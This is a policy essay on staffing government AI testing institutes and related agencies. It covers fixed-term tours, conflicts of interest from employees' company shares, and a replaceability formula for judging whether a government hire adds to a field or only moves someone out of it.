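Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants the US AI testing centre to recruit people for tours of duty because the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. If everyone in its roughly 35 posts served a two-year tour, the centre would have to hire 17 or 18 people a year. The UK institute has grown by about twice that number a year, so hiring at that rate seems possible if the centre has the money and candidates trust it not to dismiss them early.

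A limited term can attract people who would refuse a permanent job. Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, told GAO that university researchers liked working on major federal projects without giving up their tenure. They said one person on loan to the agency managed AI research that led to major innovations in voice recognition. Giving up a company salary, as some of the UK institute's staff did, is also easier for two years than for a whole career.

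Tours also train people in work they can continue elsewhere. In 2025, 41 of the 95 officers in the Epidemic Intelligence Service worked in state, local or tribal health departments and similar organisations instead of at the CDC. Where officers train seems to affect their later careers. Two-thirds of the alumni who became state epidemiologists had trained in a state or local department, according to So and colleagues.

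AI institutes could spread knowledge in the same way. A researcher who has seen how ministers use test results can design more useful tests at a nonprofit, and one who returns to a company will better understand what officials need to know about its models.

So far, though, most of the movement under the US loan programme has been into government. The agencies that GAO reviewed took in 519 people in five years and sent out only 41, one of them from the Energy Department. Officials said they could not spare an employee for several years, especially if the post stayed empty. Universities and nonprofits that lend staff face the same problem, and a small research group may find an absence harder to manage than a large department would.

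### What an agency loses

A short posting can also draw talent away from places that need it. The Epidemic Intelligence Service admitted foreign officers partly to strengthen disease control in other countries, but most of them stayed at the CDC. Temate-Tiagueu and colleagues concluded that the service might be taking expertise from those countries. In 2021 the service began a trial in which CDC offices abroad could nominate local candidates, who agreed to work for those offices for at least two years after the training.

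Agencies also lose knowledge that isn't in their files, such as which of a contractor's promises proved unreliable. If most of a team starts at the same time, most of it will also leave at about the same time, so an agency should stagger start dates.

Tours are a poor replacement for the permanent staff the government has just dismissed. The Trump administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Even at full strength, the Tech Force would replace only 5 percent of them, and many of its members are less experienced. When a congressman asked Kratsios how the government could recruit technologists who were nervous about working for it after the firings, Kratsios answered that the Tech Force was different because companies supported it. That may reassure people who have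 a guaranteed job to return to, but most of the early-career recruits do not.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expects many of the scheme's members to leave for the private sector after two years, but he also wants the talent to be "resident in government long term", according to OPM. The agency seems to want both outcomes, but the scheme will end with a recruiting fair for its partner companies, which will probably do more to help members leave than to keep them in government.

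The government could keep more of these people by making it easier for them to stay. LawAI recommends letting anyone who completes the scheme take a permanent federal job without competing against the public. It suggests giving them three years to use this right, so that they could work elsewhere first and then return. A House bill would also give technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

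### Conflicts of interest

Temporary officials often come from a company that the government regulates, tests or buys from, and many expect to return to one. Those who join the Tech Force from partner companies may remain formally employed by those companies, on unpaid leave. They can also keep receiving company shares awarded to them earlier, which technology companies usually hand over in instalments.

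US law bans outside pay for government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department concluded that these shares were generally legal because they rewarded earlier work for the company. The conclusion, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), rested on several assumptions, including that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company and would work on technical projects instead of making policy. The opinion covered large, publicly traded companies but not start-ups. OpenAI, one of the partners, was not publicly traded at the time.

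OPM argues that recruiting from technology companies would be unworkable if people had to give up these shares. The point is serious because the shares can be worth far more than a government salary. But Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he would not have allowed officials who owned AI stock to advise on AI. He also doubted that members could easily stay out of matters affecting their companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OPM has promised other safeguards, such as keeping recruits from companies out of purchasing decisions.

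Staying out of a company's affairs would be especially difficult at an AI testing centre. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, and might have to avoid rivals' models too, because a damaging report on a Google model could make OpenAI's shares more valuable. That would leave the engineer with little to test. Paul Christiano has already stepped back from all model evaluations at the US centre because of his role at the OpenAI Foundation.

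Selling the shares solves this part of the problem but can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic after joining the UK institute. Given the rise in the company's value, each $10,000 he sold could have become as much as $2.25 million, though new share issues would have reduced this. The Star reported that he called the decision "expensive" but right. An employee with a mortgage and no other wealth might reasonably refuse to sell.

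Even an official who has sold every share may want a job at one of the companies later. Cooling-off rules, which restrict what people can do after they leave government, are supposed to deal with this. US law generally bars former officials from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific case they worked on, but it does not stop them from working for the company. Energy Department officials told GAO that such restrictions had still led some candidates to turn down a temporary posting.

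A stricter rule could ban AI testers from joining any company whose models they had tested. Since the institutes test models from all the leading companies, this would rule out most of the jobs these researchers are best qualified for, and would probably deter many more recruits than the current rules do. A more practical rule might let testers take the job but bar them, for a few months, from working on their new employer's dealings with the institute.

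### Which work suits short stays

Short stays suit projects with a clear end. An AI researcher can design a test, run it on several models and publish the method within two years, and colleagues can keep using the software afterwards. DARPA's research programmes and outbreak investigations also have a clear end. In these jobs, recent outside experience is often more useful than knowledge of the agency.

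Short postings are poorly suited to oversight. An NNSA official who supervises a contractor needs to remember what it promised several years ago and recognise when a new cost estimate is too optimistic. The contractor's managers may have worked at the site for decades, which would give them an advantage over an official who arrived last year. Arms-control verification has the same difficulty, since a treaty can last much longer than a posting and the other country may keep the same negotiators throughout.

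People on loan can lead projects, but OPM says they cannot do the annual performance reviews of federal staff. A leader on a short tour may leave before the people they hired are productive. Keeping other senior staff is more important where directors change often, as at the UK institute.

AI institutes could use long-serving staff to run the organisation, handle classified information and deal with the companies, and bring in researchers for shorter periods. If half of an institute's 100 posts had five-year stays and half had two-year stays, it would need 35 hires a year and work at about 83 percent of full capacity. That is 15 fewer hires than if everyone stayed for two years, and the institute would still bring in 25 people a year on two-year stays with recent experience outside government.

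## When a government hire adds to a field and when it only moves someone

A government hire adds to a field only if the person's new work is worth more than the work it displaces elsewhere.

### The calculation

The net gain from one government hire is G − pA(1 − rq), where:

- G is the value of the person's work in government.
- p is the chance that they would otherwise have done other work that reduces the same risk.
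- A is the value of that other work.
- r is the chance that their old employer refills the post.
- q is the replacement's productivity as a share of the original person's.

If someone leaves work worth A and nobody replaces them, the field loses A. If a replacement arrives with probability r and does a share q of the work, the average loss falls to A(1 − rq). The field loses this only if the person would otherwise have been doing such work. If the probability of that is p, the expected loss is pA(1 − rq).

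The table uses invented numbers, with A set at 1 throughout.

| Recruit | G | p | r | q | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher whose government work is fully used | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| The same researcher, held back by secrecy or lack of authority | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| Engineer from ordinary industry, in the same restricted post | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
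| Founder of a small group that cannot replace them | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The field loses 0.48 when the safety researcher leaves, so the government post has to contribute at least that much to make up for it. It loses only 0.12 when the engineer leaves, so even a post with little influence is worth filling with someone from outside the field.

For someone deciding whether to accept a government job, the calculation changes because another candidate might do it instead. If the runner-up would do 80 percent as well, the safety researcher adds only 0.2 in government, while leaving their current job still loses the field 0.48. But 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns against assuming that the runner-up would be nearly as good. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the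 next. The runner-up may also do useful work elsewhere. The article suggests asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. A researcher thinking of leaving a nonprofit could ask their current employer a similar question to get a rough idea of r and q.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats replacements as if they came from outside the field, but they may also leave useful work behind. Suppose each replacement is as likely as the original recruit to have been doing such work, their old post is just as hard to refill, and their old work was worth as much as their new work. Each replacement then restores qA but causes a further loss of qL, where L is the total loss, so L = p(A − rqA + rqL). Solving for L gives pA(1 − rq) ÷ (1 − prq).

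With this chain of replacements included, the loss from the safety researcher's departure is 0.71, and the net gain falls from 0.52 to 0.29. The engineer's result hardly changes, falling from 0.28 to 0.27. If p is 1, the field is closed and filling one vacancy always opens another, so the loss is A however quickly employers refill their posts.

New government posts can also attract people who would not otherwise have entered the field. If every five new posts bring in one such person, whose work is worth 0.8, that adds 0.16 per post. This would turn the loss of 0.08 in the table into a gain of 0.08.

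How often a government hire adds to a field depends on whether the field is short of people or of jobs. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one more person entering an ordinary job market creates 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs. In the simplest model of supply and demand, the jobs created by an extra person and the workers added by an extra post sum to one, so if an extra person creates 0.2 jobs, an extra post adds 0.8 workers. AI safety has many more trained juniors than openings, so a junior post probably adds almost a full worker. A senior post mostly moves someone already in the field, because there are few experienced research leaders.

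A senior researcher's old job is worth more than their own research if they also train juniors. If supervising four juniors is worth as much as that research, A doubles to 2. The loss then doubles to 0.96, and the gain in the table's best case falls to 0.04. The gain recovers if the researcher also trains juniors in the government job.

### Public research money and scientists' pay

The economist Austan Goolsbee found that part of public research money goes to raising scientists' pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* compares federal spending with wages from a large US household survey. It covers 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel (1999) in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not. This makes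 it less likely that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP. Goolsbee's estimates, reported in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001), imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If all the money had gone to physicists' salaries, an 11 percent increase would have bought only about 4.5 percent more of their time (1.11 ÷ 1.062 = 1.045). Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Private employers also have to pay more, so they can afford less research.

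These results apply most directly to the nuclear weapons laboratories, which hire physicists for defence work. Much of the increase in weapons funding that NNSA wants for fiscal 2027 is for buildings, but the part spent on scientists will probably raise their pay as well as their number.

The results apply less well to the AI institutes. Goolsbee's argument depends on salaries making up most of research spending, but the UK institute spends less than a quarter of its budget on pay for technical staff. It also pays far less than AI companies do, so it can hardly be driving up their salaries. It could still displace work by hiring people who care more about the job than the pay.

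More people can enter a field over time, but slowly. Romer found that US universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural sciences and engineering from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, rising to 19,000 by 1995. Between 1986 and 1995, the annual number rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners. Employers that can hire only citizens, such as the weapons laboratories for their most secret work, therefore cannot recruit from the group that grew fastest. The UK institute can recruit from almost anywhere, so its hiring is less likely to use up the local supply of experts.

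Romer also considered the defence that subsidies might move scientists to better projects even if the total number of scientists stays the same. In the formula, G would then be larger than A. He noted that even strong supporters of the subsidies hesitated to claim that governments choose projects better than the market does. That claim is easier to defend for work on catastrophic risks, because the market does not pay companies for most of the harm they prevent.

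### Whether public research draws in private research

More recent evidence points the other way. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 percent. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and productivity improved. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. Because governments may fund industries that were going to grow anyway, they used predicted changes in defence research to isolate the effect of the funding.

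This does not necessarily contradict Goolsbee, because Moretti and colleagues measured spending, which can rise partly because the same scientists are paid more. But the productivity gains suggest that the extra money also bought some useful research.

The finding is most relevant to BARDA's contracts with companies, because a company that has built a laboratory for a government contract may well spend its own money on related products. It is less relevant to the AI institutes, which do much of their work themselves. Their grants to outside researchers are closer to what the study measured, but many of the recipients may be universities and nonprofits with little money of their own to add.

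### Public jobs and private jobs

Studies of whole economies generally find that public jobs displace private ones. Behar and Mok found full displacement in data for up to 194 countries between 1988 and 2011. They also describe an earlier study of 17 rich countries by Algan and colleagues, in which 100 new public jobs displaced 150 private ones and left 33 more people unemployed. In the later published version of their paper, Behar and Mok add that government activities may still help the economy in other ways.

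Local studies have found less displacement. IZA World of Labor's *The effects of public sector employment on the economy* describes British research in which each additional public job added 0.5 jobs in construction and services and eliminated 0.4 in manufacturing. The total number of private jobs did not change significantly.

In *The impact of public employment* (2021), Becker, Heblich and Sturm studied Bonn, which unexpectedly became the capital of West Germany in 1949. They compared it with a weighted average of other cities that had developed similarly before then. Their summary on VoxEU reports that each public job eliminated about 0.2 jobs in industry and created just over one elsewhere in the private sector. They consider this an upper limit, because a new capital attracts diplomats, lobbyists and visitors.

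A job at a new restaurant in Bonn counts as private employment, but it doesn't make up for the loss of a safety researcher. The studies are more useful for explaining when government jobs displace private ones. Algan and colleagues found more displacement in countries where the government spent more on things that private companies could also provide. Similarly, an institute that runs the same tests as METR competes with it, but one that releases free testing software makes METR's staff more productive.

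IZA World of Labor's review found that displacement is worst when public jobs pay much better than private ones and their pay does not adjust to local conditions. AI testers, by contrast, usually earn less in government than in the private sector.

### Which term matters most for each employer

For the UK AI institute, the most important term is p, the chance that the recruit would have worked on AI safety anyway. p was probably close to 1 for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, but might be 0.1 for a security engineer from a bank.

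The institute may also cause nonprofits to lose researchers indirectly, without competing with them for staff. When a researcher leaves Google DeepMind for the institute, DeepMind can afford to hire a replacement and may hire one from a nonprofit.

For the US AI testing centre, the main uncertainty is G. The US government has great power over AI companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. But the centre's test of one model seems to have had little effect on that decision, and it has since published less of its work.

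G can also change after someone accepts the job. If a researcher's work is worth 1 a year for two years and 0.4 in the third, the average is 0.8, and the net gain falls from 0.52 to 0.32 a year. Candidates can't predict such a change, but they can ask who will receive their results and whether they will be free to publish them.

**The nuclear weapons agency.** A new physics graduate who joins Los Alamos would probably not have worked on nuclear risk otherwise, so p is close to zero and the net gain is almost equal to G. For warhead work, G depends on how much one thinks deterrence prevents war.

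Moving an experienced scientist from a laboratory to a federal office is different, because p is 1 and a replacement takes years to train. Suppose the laboratory has a 95 percent chance of refilling the post, and the replacement produces nothing for three years and then works at 90 percent of the scientist's level. Over ten years, the replacement would average 63 percent of the scientist's output. Allowing for the chance that the post stays empty, the laboratory loses about 40 percent of that output. The move could easily still be worthwhile, because the agency has so few officials for the contracts they supervise.

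**The State Department's arms-control bureaus.** G varies widely from year to year because only officials can negotiate a treaty, and in some years there may be nothing to negotiate. If an expert's work is worth 0.2 in each of nine quiet years and 5 in one year of serious talks, the average is 0.68. That would justify hiring the safety researcher in the first example, whose departure meant a loss of 0.48, but a government that judged the post by a quiet year would abolish it.

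At the biodefense agencies, whether a hire adds to the field depends on the kind of staff. The preparedness office has been short of people who can buy vaccines and manage contracts. Most candidates for these jobs would otherwise have done purchasing work outside biodefense, so hiring them takes almost no one from the field. For nurses called up in a pandemic, both r and the gain may be close to zero.

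### How a state employer can widen a field

The UK institute's evaluation of Mythos is good evidence that government work can be worth more than similar work elsewhere. Access to the model was part of the reason, but the institute's larger advantage is that officials are more likely to act on its findings. METR has also studied companies' most capable internal models, so a nonprofit might have been able to run similar tests. It seems much less likely that a nonprofit could have persuaded ministers to write to business leaders about the results in the same month.

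Governments also bring money that donors do not have to provide. The UK institute's annual budget is about eleven times what METR spent in 2024. Public money does little for METR, which is short of qualified people rather than funds, but it does more for junior researchers. Suppose a recent graduate of a training fellowship has a 30 percent chance of finding another job in AI safety, and the employer offering that job could certainly hire someone 95 percent as good instead. The field's expected loss from the government's hire is then only 0.015 (0.3 × 0.05), and nearly all of G is a net gain.

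That calculation assumes the government has someone to train the graduate. An institute could hire senior staff from nonprofits to do this, but it would displace less work by recruiting experienced managers from elsewhere in the technology industry and pairing them with a few safety specialists.

A large state employer can also sustain a field that nobody else will fund, as NNSA does for warhead design. For AI, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that collective action must include rebuilding the government's expertise. Such hiring is worth more if the new experts have authority and expect to keep their jobs.

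### How it can narrow one

When a government employs most of a field, few outsiders can check its work. This is a serious problem in nuclear weapons, but secrecy causes most of it and would still limit outside checks if the government employed fewer people. In AI safety, most researchers work outside government and remain free to criticise it.

Concentration also lets one political decision remove many experts at once, as happened at the CDC and the State Department in 2025. Nonprofits can also suffer sudden losses, as when Redwood Research lost almost all its donations in a single year, but a donor who stops funding one group does not usually stop others from hiring its staff. A government-wide hiring freeze rules out the most obvious other jobs for a dismissed official, and people with skills that only governments use may have to change profession.

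A dismissal can turn a good hire into a loss for the field. The safety researcher whose move to government adds 0.52 a year will have added 1.04 after two years. If the government then dismisses the researcher, and the researcher leaves AI safety altogether, the field loses 0.48 a year compared with what would have happened without the government job. These losses cancel the gain a little over two years after the dismissal.

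This makes a staff loan with a guaranteed right to return more attractive than it first appears. The home employer might have only a 20 percent chance of finding temporary cover, so the loan would take 0.84 a year from the field, for a net gain of only 0.16 even if the government work was worth 1. The gain over two years is 0.32. But if the government ends the posting early, the researcher can go back to work that still reduces the risk. Three years after leaving government, the researcher on loan has still added 0.32, while the one who took a permanent post and then left the field has caused a net loss of 0.40.
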